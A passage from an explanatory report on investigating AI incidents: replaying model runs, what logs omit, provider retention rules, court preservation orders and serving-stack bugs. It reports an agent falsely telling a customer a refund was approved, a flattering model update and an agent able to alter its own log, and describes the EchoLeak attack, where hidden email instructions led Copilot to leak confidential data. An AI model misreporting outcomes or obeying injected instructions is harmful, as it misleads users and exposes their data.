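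Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran a small comparison of replays on a hosted model and on a server they controlled. When they resent identical requests to the hosted model, with the same seed and a temperature of 1, none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. On the server they controlled, all 34 calls matched bit for bit, as did two complete agent runs. The hosted sample is tiny, and the requests went through an intermediary that may have discarded the seed, but the result suggests that a replay can fail because of where the model runs, even if the log has no faults.

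An investigator who has the weights but cannot regenerate a logged text can still check it by feeding it back into the model and measuring the probability the model assigns to each token. If the original run used a temperature of zero, nearly every logged token should be the model's first choice or almost tied with it. A token to which the model assigns a very low probability would suggest that the investigator has the wrong snapshot or an incomplete context. This check is weaker than exact replay but much less sensitive to small rounding differences, because the model predicts each token from the logged text before it, so an early difference does not change the text used for later predictions.

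### Agents and record-and-replay

So far the context has stayed the same. But an agent builds up its context as it works, and much of it comes from outside. Web pages change, files move, and the clock shows a different time on each run. Other agents may also respond differently, since they are subject to the same variation.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes between a live rerun, in which the agent uses its tools again, and a controlled replay, in which the experimenter supplies a frozen environment or prepared responses. A different result in a live rerun could come from the agent or from changes in its surroundings. Controlled replay removes those changes, but someone has to decide in advance what happens when the agent requests something that isn't in the recording.

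The usual way to supply prepared responses is record-and-replay, a technique programmers have long used for debugging. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a version for agents. The developer marks each point at which the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. Each time the agent passes one of these points, the software saves the input and output. During replay, the software returns the saved outputs instead of making the calls. The third call to a tool gets the third saved response, and the replay stops with an error if the agent makes more or fewer calls than in the original run.

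If the software returns every saved output, including the model's, the run will repeat perfectly. Chawla and Koul found no differences in 20 repetitions of six recorded failures. But because the model never runs, this method tests only the harness and is not exact replay in the sense used here. The six test agents also used simulated models in the original runs, so the experiment gives no evidence about repeating a real model's run.

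The method is more informative when the developer runs one part live. In one of the six failures, a trading tool misreads a dollar amount as a number of shares. Asked to sell about $1,000 of stock, it sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chawla and Koul replayed the model's original instruction and ran the tool with new code, which blocked the sale. They did much the same for the other five, and in each case the old code failed their test and the repaired code passed. This is a good way to test a fix to a tool, but it cannot explain why a model gave a bad instruction, because the instruction comes from the recording.

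To study the model, an investigator has to run it live and take only the tools' responses from the log. This works as long as the model makes the same requests as before. In the original kettle conversation, the assistant replied before the authorisation check had returned. On a rerun, it might correctly wait and ask for the result again, but the log contains no response to that request because the assistant didn't make it in the original run.

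Even a trivial difference in a tool call can prevent a replay from finding the recorded response. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up each response by the tool's name and a code computed from the exact arguments, so any change to the arguments changes the code and the lookup fails. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, calls such misses unavoidable because an agent may write a city's name slightly differently.

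Researchers deal with missing responses in different ways. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests how well models use tools, an agent that takes a completely new route gets an error message and fails the task. That keeps the scores comparable, but it could mislead an investigator, since an agent that behaved better than it did in the incident might fail only because the recording had no response to its request. *GroupTravelBench* finds the eight most similar recorded requests and has another language model write a plausible response. It stores these invented responses separately from the real records. An investigator should do the same, because anything the agent does after an invented response is evidence about a situation that never occurred.

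Recordings can also leave out the links between events. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan and colleagues (2026) save a multi-agent system's model and tool outputs, along with the order of events and which events depended on which. Without the order and dependencies, a replay might give an agent a message before the event that prompted it.

### How faithful are agent replays?

The best evidence on real models comes from *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026). Gonuguntla had two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model try to fix real software bugs by typing commands. She then replayed each run from two points, 30 and 70 per cent of the way through. From each point, she executed the recorded commands up to there in a fresh copy of the computer environment, gave the model the original history and let it continue at temperature zero.

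Rebuilding the environment worked almost perfectly. Of 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99 per cent gave the same return code, which indicates whether a command succeeded. This is a fairly coarse check, since a command can succeed both times and print different output. The models were much less consistent than the environment.

| Model and restart point | Reruns that differed from the original | Remaining original actions repeated before the first difference |
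|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, at 30% | 95.5% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, at 70% | 90.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, at 30% | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, at 70% | 50.0% | 85.8% |

The two models differed in both size and the compressed number format used for their weights, so the experiment cannot show which difference made the larger model more repeatable. It does show that a temperature of zero does not guarantee an exact repeat, and that investigators have to measure the amount of variation for each set-up. None of the 359 reruns with the original model changed whether the bug got fixed. This offers limited reassurance, because the models fixed at most 3 per cent of the bugs in the original runs, leaving few successes that could have become failures on a rerun.

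Gonuguntla explains that agents drift so far because each action determines what the agent sees next, which in turn affects its next action. Replaying a log means assuming that the rest of the recorded events would have happened anyway, which is no longer true once the agent has done something different. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's trial with a hosted model, 52 of the 56 calls the agent made on its reruns were already off the original path. They conclude that a live rerun yields roughly one call that an investigator can compare with the original.

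A simple calculation shows how quickly small differences add up. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, and each has a 0.99 probability of repeating exactly, given that all the earlier ones did. The probability that the whole run repeats is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134,

or about 13 per cent. There is an even chance that the rerun will have left the original path by step 69. To have a 95 per cent chance of repeating the whole run, the investigator would need each step to repeat about 99.97 per cent of the time.

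Real runs are less regular than this. In the Feynman experiment, the first 102 tokens never varied, and then two wordings were close enough in probability that the model could produce either. But the calculation suggests restarting close to the failure. If the investigator can restore the agent's state at step 190, only ten steps have to repeat, and the probability of an exact repeat rises to about 90 per cent. In Gonuguntla's experiment, too, reruns that started later repeated a larger share of the remaining actions.

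The percentage of runs that match depends on what the investigator compares. Liu and Lu found that the test's verdict matched in 70 of their 71 cases, and the other run did not finish. The 42 matches mentioned earlier came from a stricter comparison that also required the printed text and databases to match. Much of the difference came from login tokens, which the simulated apps issue with randomly chosen expiry times. Only one of the 30 runs with two or more login requests matched under the stricter comparison, while all 41 of the other runs did.

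A login token's expiry time is often unimportant, but it can affect whether two reconstructions of a run behave the same way. Liu and Lu took two reconstructions of the same run, both of which had passed every check, logged out of each, and tried to use an earlier login token. One reconstruction accepted it and let them change a playlist. The other refused it because the earlier token happened to be identical to the one they had just cancelled. They recommend reporting separately whether the text, the stored data and the outcome match, instead of just calling a run "replayable".

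Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, takes a similar view of the model's own actions. He does not assume that they will match the original on replay, and his software reports how often they do. He observes that a model running locally, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, repeats exactly. Few incidents happen under those conditions.

### What an exact replay proves

If the shop did run the refund assistant in such an arrangement, and a rerun reproduces a long reply to the customer token for token, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The investigator can conclude that the log contains enough to produce the reply without any unrecorded instruction or missing document. The log may still lack things that had no effect on this output, as Liu and Lu's login tokens show.

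A failed replay is harder to interpret. The log may be incomplete or someone may have altered it, but a busier server could also have changed which of two similarly likely words the model chose. Investigators often don't need an exact match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp advise researchers to state whether their explanation depends on repeating the same path or only on getting the same range of outcomes, and to measure whichever they need.

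Even a perfect replay does not identify the cause. Each time the shop reruns the conversation, the order record is ambiguous, the instruction about authority is missing, and the authorisation check is late. The assistant will announce the refund again whichever of these was responsible. With the same seed, it will do so every time, even if the original reply had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring.

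## What do the logs leave out, and how long are they kept?

The shop can rerun the refund assistant faithfully only if the log holds everything that was in the model's context. Few logs do, because engineers keep them mostly to find bugs and watch costs, and save only what they need for that. The log may also be deleted before anyone notices the incident. Model providers delete many conversations within 30 days, and some customers have arranged for them to store none.

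### What the model was given

The customer with the broken kettle can save only her question and the assistant's reply. An exact replay also needs the rest of the context, word for word:

- the hidden instructions in force that day, with the descriptions of the available tools
- the refund policy, or any other document that the harness retrieved
- any notes the assistant had saved about this customer in earlier conversations
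- the order record and the result of the eligibility check
- the earlier messages, in whatever form the harness passed them on
- any reasoning from earlier steps that was still in the context

The hidden instructions usually sit in a file that developers edit to change the assistant's behavior. If the log records only the file's name, a rerun will use today's version. The shop may well have added a line about refund approvals as soon as the customer complained, so the rerun would test the repaired assistant. These instructions alone can explain an incident. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025, a change to the hidden instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The users' messages would not have revealed the cause.

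A log may likewise link to the refund policy instead of including its text, and the policy may have changed since. The assistant's saved notes can change even faster, because it may revise them after every conversation. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, notes written with the company's memory tool stay in the customer's own storage, so the shop has to keep any old versions itself.

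Several companies may hold parts of the tool results. OpenAI tells developers that anything an agent sends to an outside service falls under that service's retention policy. When an agent runs code on OpenAI's machines, it works in a temporary container, and OpenAI deletes the files when the container expires. An investigator could therefore have the agent's command and its final answer but not the intermediate file.

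A log can also lose the order of events. If the shop's software sorts entries by when each check started, the authorisation check will appear above the reply. A reader may then wrongly think the assistant had the result when it wrote to the customer. An agent that can write to its own log could also alter it.

### When the transcript contains too much

A complete transcript can also mislead an investigator, because it may include text that was no longer in the model's context. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and long contexts cost more, so harnesses shorten them. Anthropic offers a feature that clears old tool results and reasoning from the context as it processes a request. The shop's transcript may still contain everything that this feature removed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offer "compaction", which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary.

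Suppose the kettle conversation had been long, and the eligibility check had returned "eligible, subject to authorisation". The harness then summarised the conversation so far and shortened that result to "customer is eligible for a refund", so the condition was no longer in the context when the model replied. Someone reading the full transcript would see the condition and wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it. Someone rerunning the model on the full transcript would probably get a correct reply, and might wrongly attribute the original failure to chance.

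The investigator needs the summary itself to find this out. Anthropic returns it to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request. OpenAI keeps no data from compaction if the customer has turned storage off. If the shop's harness deleted the summary after use, there may be no other copy.

The obvious remedy is to save the exact context every time the harness calls the model, but this uses a lot of storage. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 500 tokens, so that the final context is 100,000 tokens long. Saving the full context at every step means saving

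500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 10,050,000 tokens,

or about 100 times the length of the final context. Compression would remove much of the repetition. Many developers would rather save only what is new at each step, but an investigator then has to rebuild each context using the harness as it was on the day, including its rules for shortening. A short code computed from each full context would at least show whether the rebuilt version was right. Anthropic briefly keeps fingerprints of this kind for another purpose, to help developers compare one request with the next.

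### Reasoning, and what the customer never typed

Some providers show customers only a summary of the model's chain of thought, and others withhold it entirely. An investigator can still try to replay a single reply, since the model will generate new reasoning, but cannot compare that reasoning with the original. Missing reasoning is a bigger problem in a long agent run, because reasoning from one step may stay in the context for the next, and the investigator then needs it to reconstruct the model's input.

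Outsiders have even less information. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary reports, which usually leave out the model's chain of thought because it may be sensitive. They also warn that this written reasoning does not always reflect how the model produced its answer.

Other relevant facts were never in the model's context. For example, someone at the shop may have already promised the customer a refund by telephone, or she may have bought a new kettle because of the assistant's message. An exact replay does not require these facts, because the model did not have them. But the investigator needs them to understand what the customer was asking and how the false approval harmed her, and she may be the only person who can supply them. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer such information, including which accounts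 and permissions they had given an agent.

### Matching records to possible causes

Even a large log is hard to use without some idea of what to look for. Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and ask which records would help confirm or rule out each one. They drew on methods from other safety-critical fields, including a scheme that classifies the factors in aviation accidents, from an organisation's practices down to individual unsafe acts.

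Besides the system and contextual factors described earlier, their framework has a category for cognitive errors, which are visible flaws in how an agent carries out its task. They divide these into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. The terms are meant to suggest hypotheses, and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does. Applied to the refund case, the framework gives something like this:

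| Type of factor | Possible cause of the false approval | Records that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training rewarded reassuring answers | Training documentation; a list of changes between model versions |
| System | The hidden instructions did not mention authority to approve refunds | The instructions in force that day |
| System | The harness sent the reply without waiting for the second check | Logs from each part of the harness, with times |
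| Contextual | The order record was ambiguous | The exact text that the lookup returned |
| Contextual | The authorisation service was slow | The tool's errors, response times and state |
| Cognitive | The agent treated "eligible" as "approved" | The agent's reasoning, reply and actions |

Several of these factors may have combined, as they do in most air accidents. The framework stops an investigator from settling on whichever explanation is best recorded. For example, the shop can easily print the order record but probably has no access to the provider's training documentation, so it may blame the record.

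The cognitive errors are the hardest to tell apart. The agent may have overlooked that a second check was outstanding, or misunderstood the word "eligible". It may have recognised the difference and answered anyway, or tried to wait and made a mistake in calling the tool. All four would have produced the same message to the customer. The chain of thought might show which one occurred, but only if it was kept and accurately reflects the agent's reasoning.

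Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to people's work email. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot might then reveal confidential information without the recipient doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem. Public notices described the attack, but not how Copilot's defences worked or why the model complied. The model may have treated the instructions as the user's own, or identified them as coming from elsewhere and followed them anyway. To tell which happened and judge whether the fix was adequate, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and a record of changes to the defences.

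EchoLeak is a limited test of the framework, because Ezell and colleagues had only public information and could not show that the extra records would have settled the question. The case does show how much of a well-publicised failure can remain unexplained to outsiders.

### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report give the exact version of the model and system, the tools involved, settings such as temperature and seed, and a redacted log. They also recommend that developers, and the companies that deploy their agents, keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other part of the system, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers. Developers and deployers should also record each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. After a serious incident, they should let investigators see all this and run the same model version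 in the same software environment.

A reader can still follow a redacted log but can't replay it exactly, because blacking out the customer's name and order number changes the tokens in the context. Even the failure rate may change if the missing details affected the model. Filling the gaps with invented details has the same drawback as inventing a tool's responses.

Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard period for keeping complete logs, which developers would extend if an incident needs further investigation. They would also keep logs for longer from the start where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when agents help with financial decisions or can buy things from a user's accounts. A refund agent with access to payments would probably qualify for the longer period. They acknowledge that, without regulation, most of this depends on companies volunteering. There is no secure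 shared system for sending sensitive records to investigators, and companies may fear that keeping detailed evidence of their failures will add to their legal liability.

### How long the providers keep their copies

The shop can save its own log, subject to privacy law, whatever the provider does. The provider's copy matters if the shop's log is incomplete or if an investigator wants to check that nobody has altered it.

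Companies such as the shop usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. OpenAI keeps prompts and responses from its API in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. It may also store conversations as part of the service, and how long depends on the interface the developer chose. One interface for managing conversations keeps them until the developer deletes them, while another generally stores nothing beyond the monitoring log. A developer who chooses an interface without thinking about incidents may still be deciding how much evidence will be kept.

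Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also sets a 30-day limit for ordinary API use. But according to the company's technical documentation, it does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models. The two are compatible if "within 30 days" can mean immediately, but the shop would be unwise to count on Anthropic having a copy.

In consumer apps, chats generally last until the user deletes them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company then permanently deletes them within 30 days, except for chats it must keep for security or legal reasons or has already separated from the user's account. Temporary chats do not appear in a user's history, but OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ* says the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. Anthropic's consumer apps have the same 30-day limit after deletion. If users let Anthropic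 train on their chats, its *How long do you store my data?* says it may keep a version without their identities for up to five years. That version might help someone study a model's general behaviour, but an investigator would struggle to find one person's incident in it.

Some records last much longer. Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the usage rules, and the scores those systems gave it for up to seven. It keeps the data attached to user feedback and bug reports for five years, so a user who promptly reports a bad answer may preserve the evidence without realising it. For business customers that use its Compliance API, Anthropic stores transcripts of agent sessions that ran on employees' own computers for six years by default. The available evidence therefore varies widely with how someone was using the model.

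Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider does not store prompts or responses once it has returned an answer. Customers have to apply for one, and providers still keep some data. OpenAI retains images for manual review if its systems detect possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store flagged conversations. If the shop had such an agreement and its assistant wrongly approved a refund, the provider would probably have no copy of the conversation, since a false approval is unlikely to look like misuse, and the only record would be the shop's own log.

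### European logging duties

Companies mostly set these periods themselves, but the EU's AI Act will set minimums for some systems. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change these periods.

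The duties have not yet taken effect. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Even then, an ordinary refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

Six months is much longer than the usual 30 days, but the Act does not guarantee that a run can be replayed. Article 12 requires logging of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. For most systems, it does not require the log to contain the hidden instructions, the model's reasoning or the exact context. A hiring system's log could show that it rejected an applicant, and when, but lack the input an investigator would need to run the model again.

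The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which providers would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". That wording allows for missing records without requiring companies to keep better ones.

### The fight over ChatGPT's deleted chats

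A copyright case in New York shows how the need for evidence can conflict with promises of privacy. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over their use of its journalism, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which could show the system reproducing their articles. But OpenAI was deleting some conversations because users had asked it to or privacy rules required it.

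In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused the publishers' request for "wholesale preservation" of these logs. She asked instead whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to an order to keep everything, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May, it had not said whether it would set the data aside without a court order. The publishers had by then submitted figures suggesting that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted from then on.

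The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, arguing that the order would make it disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions of people. She declined, and in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had been using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

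The judge's inference applies more widely. A user who has talked an agent into doing something harmful has a reason to delete the record. If people are more likely to delete conversations in which something went wrong, the surviving logs are a biased sample, and an investigator who counts failures in them may underestimate how often a model fails, however many logs there are.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API customers, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI stored no data for that last group, so an order against deletion would not have affected them.

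OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after a little over four months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required the company to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named, wherever those accounts were. This narrower arrangement was possible because the publishers could say whose logs they wanted. An incident investigator often cannot do that in advance, because nobody knows yet which conversations will matter.

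The dispute then moved from keeping logs to disclosing them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text.

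In July, news publishers asked the court in a copyright case to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). OpenAI called the allegations false and accused the newspapers of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected to the case.

Anonymised logs suit a copyright case better than an incident investigation. The publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, which they can estimate from a large sample without knowing who the users were. An investigator looking into the kettle customer's incident would have to find one particular conversation, which anonymisation is meant to prevent, and would then need the details that anonymisation removes.

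### Cockpit recordings

Accident investigators have also lost evidence to short retention. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely, but nobody cut the power to the cockpit voice recorder in time. It kept only the last two hours of audio, so it had recorded over the emergency before investigators could retrieve it.

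European rules already required 25-hour recorders on new large airliners. In May 2024 the US Congress required them on newly built airliners too, and gave airlines until 2030 to refit older ones. The longer recording gives people more time to realise that a flight needs investigating, and the best argument for keeping AI logs longer is the same. In both fields, the records most likely to be lost may be those of incidents that end without an obvious disaster, because everyone carries on working.

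The loss was less damaging to the Alaska Airlines investigation than it might have been, because the NTSB could still interview the crew and examine the aircraft and the panel. It found that the panel had lacked the four bolts meant to hold it in place. If the shop and its provider have both deleted the kettle conversation, even preserved model weights will not show what was in the context that day.

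Storing chatbot logs also puts far more people's privacy at risk than storing cockpit recordings. A cockpit voice recorder captures a few employees at work, and US law bars the NTSB from publishing the recording, although the board can release relevant parts of a transcript. A chatbot's logs may contain the medical worries, legal problems and business secrets of hundreds of millions of people. Most of those conversations will never be involved in an incident, but all of them would be exposed if someone stole or misused the archive. Keeping them all for years in case an investigator wants a few would be hard to justify.

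### Keeping logs under seal

One way to reduce that risk is to keep the logs but make them difficult to open. Providers have begun to do this for some customers. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' retention for the company's powerful Mythos-class models, even from customers that otherwise have zero retention. Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work.

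By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may open them through a controlled process, for instance when an automated system has flagged something. Each access creates a record that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires otherwise. Some customers can hold their own encryption keys.

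OpenAI has a stricter version for some customers who would otherwise have zero retention. It keeps their content in encrypted logs that automated systems can check for misuse, but people can't review the content unless the law requires it. The New York court case led to a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI kept the disputed chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

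These measures answer much of the privacy objection, although a sealed archive can still leak, and a court can order a company to open it. They are less useful for explaining accidents because providers designed them mainly to catch deliberate misuse. A system that looks for cyberattacks would not normally flag a polite message about a kettle. Someone would have to ask for that conversation to be kept, so the scheme would need a way for customers to request a hold and a rule about who could read the log afterwards.

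A provider's sealed record can include the context it received, but the provider may not know what the shop's harness removed beforehand or what happened in the order database afterwards. The shop would need to keep a matching record for at least as long. The kettle customer complained after a week, so keeping both records for 30 days would have been enough. If she had waited to check her next two card statements for the refund, both could have been deleted before she wrote.

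## What happens to an investigation when the provider changes or withdraws the model?

Even with a perfect log of the kettle conversation, the shop can't rerun it without the system that wrote the reply, which another company runs. Since the incident, the provider may have updated the model, moved it to different servers or stopped offering it. Providers announce some of these changes in advance. Others become known only after customers complain, and sometimes the provider didn't know about them either.

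### What a provider can change

A provider changes the weights when it trains a model further or replaces it with another. For example, OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 gave ChatGPT users a different model under the same name, GPT-4o. A user who notices different answers usually can't tell whether the weights or something else changed. API customers have some protection because they can usually request a particular snapshot by its full name. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists one such name, claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which ends in a date. Customers can expect the same weights for as long as the provider offers that snapshot.

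A provider can change the hardware and software that run a model without changing the model's name. Engineers replace chips, rewrite software and redirect traffic, and each of these changes can introduce a fault. Even when nothing has changed, rounding and batching can alter a reply. OpenAI's system fingerprint can alert a developer that something has changed, but it doesn't identify what. Without a fingerprint, a customer can look for signs of a change only in the replies.

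The provider also controls much of what surrounds the model. A chat app adds hidden instructions to each conversation, as xAI did with Grok. Automatic filters called classifiers may block a request or a reply. Some products choose between several models, or decide how much reasoning the model does before answering. People using an app see little of this. The shop writes its own hidden instructions, so it can keep old versions and retest them, but it cannot do that with the provider's classifiers.

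| What changes | How an outside user might notice | Does a named snapshot help? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new name or an announcement; otherwise only different behaviour | Yes, until the provider retires it |
| Serving stack | A new fingerprint, if there is one; odd errors across many requests | No |
| Instructions, classifiers and routing | A notice in the product; a sudden change in style or in what the model refuses | Only with the parts that the customer controls |

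### The three Claude bugs of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in the serving stack made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's API or the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI.

On 5 August 2025, a routing bug began sending some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context, and those servers gave worse answers. The bug initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per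 cent on Vertex AI.

These percentages understate how many people had a bad experience. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation reached a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

On 25 August, engineers misconfigured some of the TPU servers. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and generated code might contain obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

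The remaining bug dated back to December 2024, when engineers found that at temperature zero, the software on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token, which it should always choose. Parts of the calculation used different levels of precision and gave different top tokens. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they deployed what they thought was a proper fix. Removing it exposed a deeper fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Because of a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, this method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not report what share of requests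 either TPU bug affected.

### Why the bugs were hard to find

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The reports also seemed contradictory, since each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms and many customers had no trouble. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with the routine traffic change.

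Privacy rules slowed the work further. As described in the previous section, Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the replies that had gone wrong. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its public status page, the company had identified the root causes by 12 September. By then, a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days would no longer have one from 5 August.

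An outsider would have struggled to find the routing bug by testing. At the original rate of 0.8 per cent, a customer would have needed about 370 independent requests to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. In the worst hour, 18 would have been enough. Repeated messages in one conversation would not have counted as independent, because the sticky routing tended to send them to the same server. The customer would also have had to recognise that an answer was worse.

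The compiler bug was hard to reproduce even for the people who ran the servers. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. They eventually reproduced it with a short program that ran only the suspect operation and gave wrong results on TPUs but correct ones on ordinary processors. This is more like putting the 737's rudder valve on a test bench than replaying an incident, because the engineers isolated a component and did not need a customer's conversation.

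Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code there as a precaution. Boeing similarly replaced its rudder valve without accepting that the valve had caused the crash.

A temporary fault in the stack can mislead someone investigating a single bad reply. If a bug like these had caused the shop's assistant to give its false approval, a rerun after the repair would probably go well, and the shop might attribute the original failure to chance. Feeding the logged reply back into the model could also mislead, because a very improbable token might have come from a server fault that no longer exists, even if the log and the snapshot were both correct.

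One useful test is to send the same request to the same snapshot on two platforms. The TPU bugs did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, so a large difference in the failure rate would have suggested that the fault was in the stack. But the customer would have had to run the test in the few days or weeks before Anthropic fixed the bugs.

### Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, users complained again that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these complaints to changes in the software around the model, in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so a developer calling the same models through it from a separate harness would not have had the problem that a Claude Code user might have had.

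On 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning could make the program look frozen. It notified users in the product, and most kept the new default. After complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

Users had no such warning of a bug introduced on 26 March. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was meant to clear the model's older reasoning from the context once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool.

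At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' everyday use reproduced the complaints. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They had the right weights, but small differences in the software were enough to hide the bug. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers have.

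The last change was an instruction, added on 16 April, that limited how much the model wrote between tool calls and in its final response. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the hidden instructions to measure the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. This counterfactual rerun explains a small average decline, but not why any particular user got poor results.

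Both post-mortems are candid and unusually detailed, but Anthropic wrote them about its own mistakes, and outsiders can check very little of either. Users could tell that something was wrong, and Anthropic says their specific examples helped it find the faults, but they could not have worked out which layer was responsible.

### When the model is withdrawn

A provider may also stop offering the model. If it withdraws the model only from a chat app, companies may still be able to use the same snapshot through the API. An investigator could then send it the logged conversation, but the app's hidden instructions and filters would be missing unless someone had saved them. Once the provider also retires the snapshot from the API, outsiders generally can't run it.

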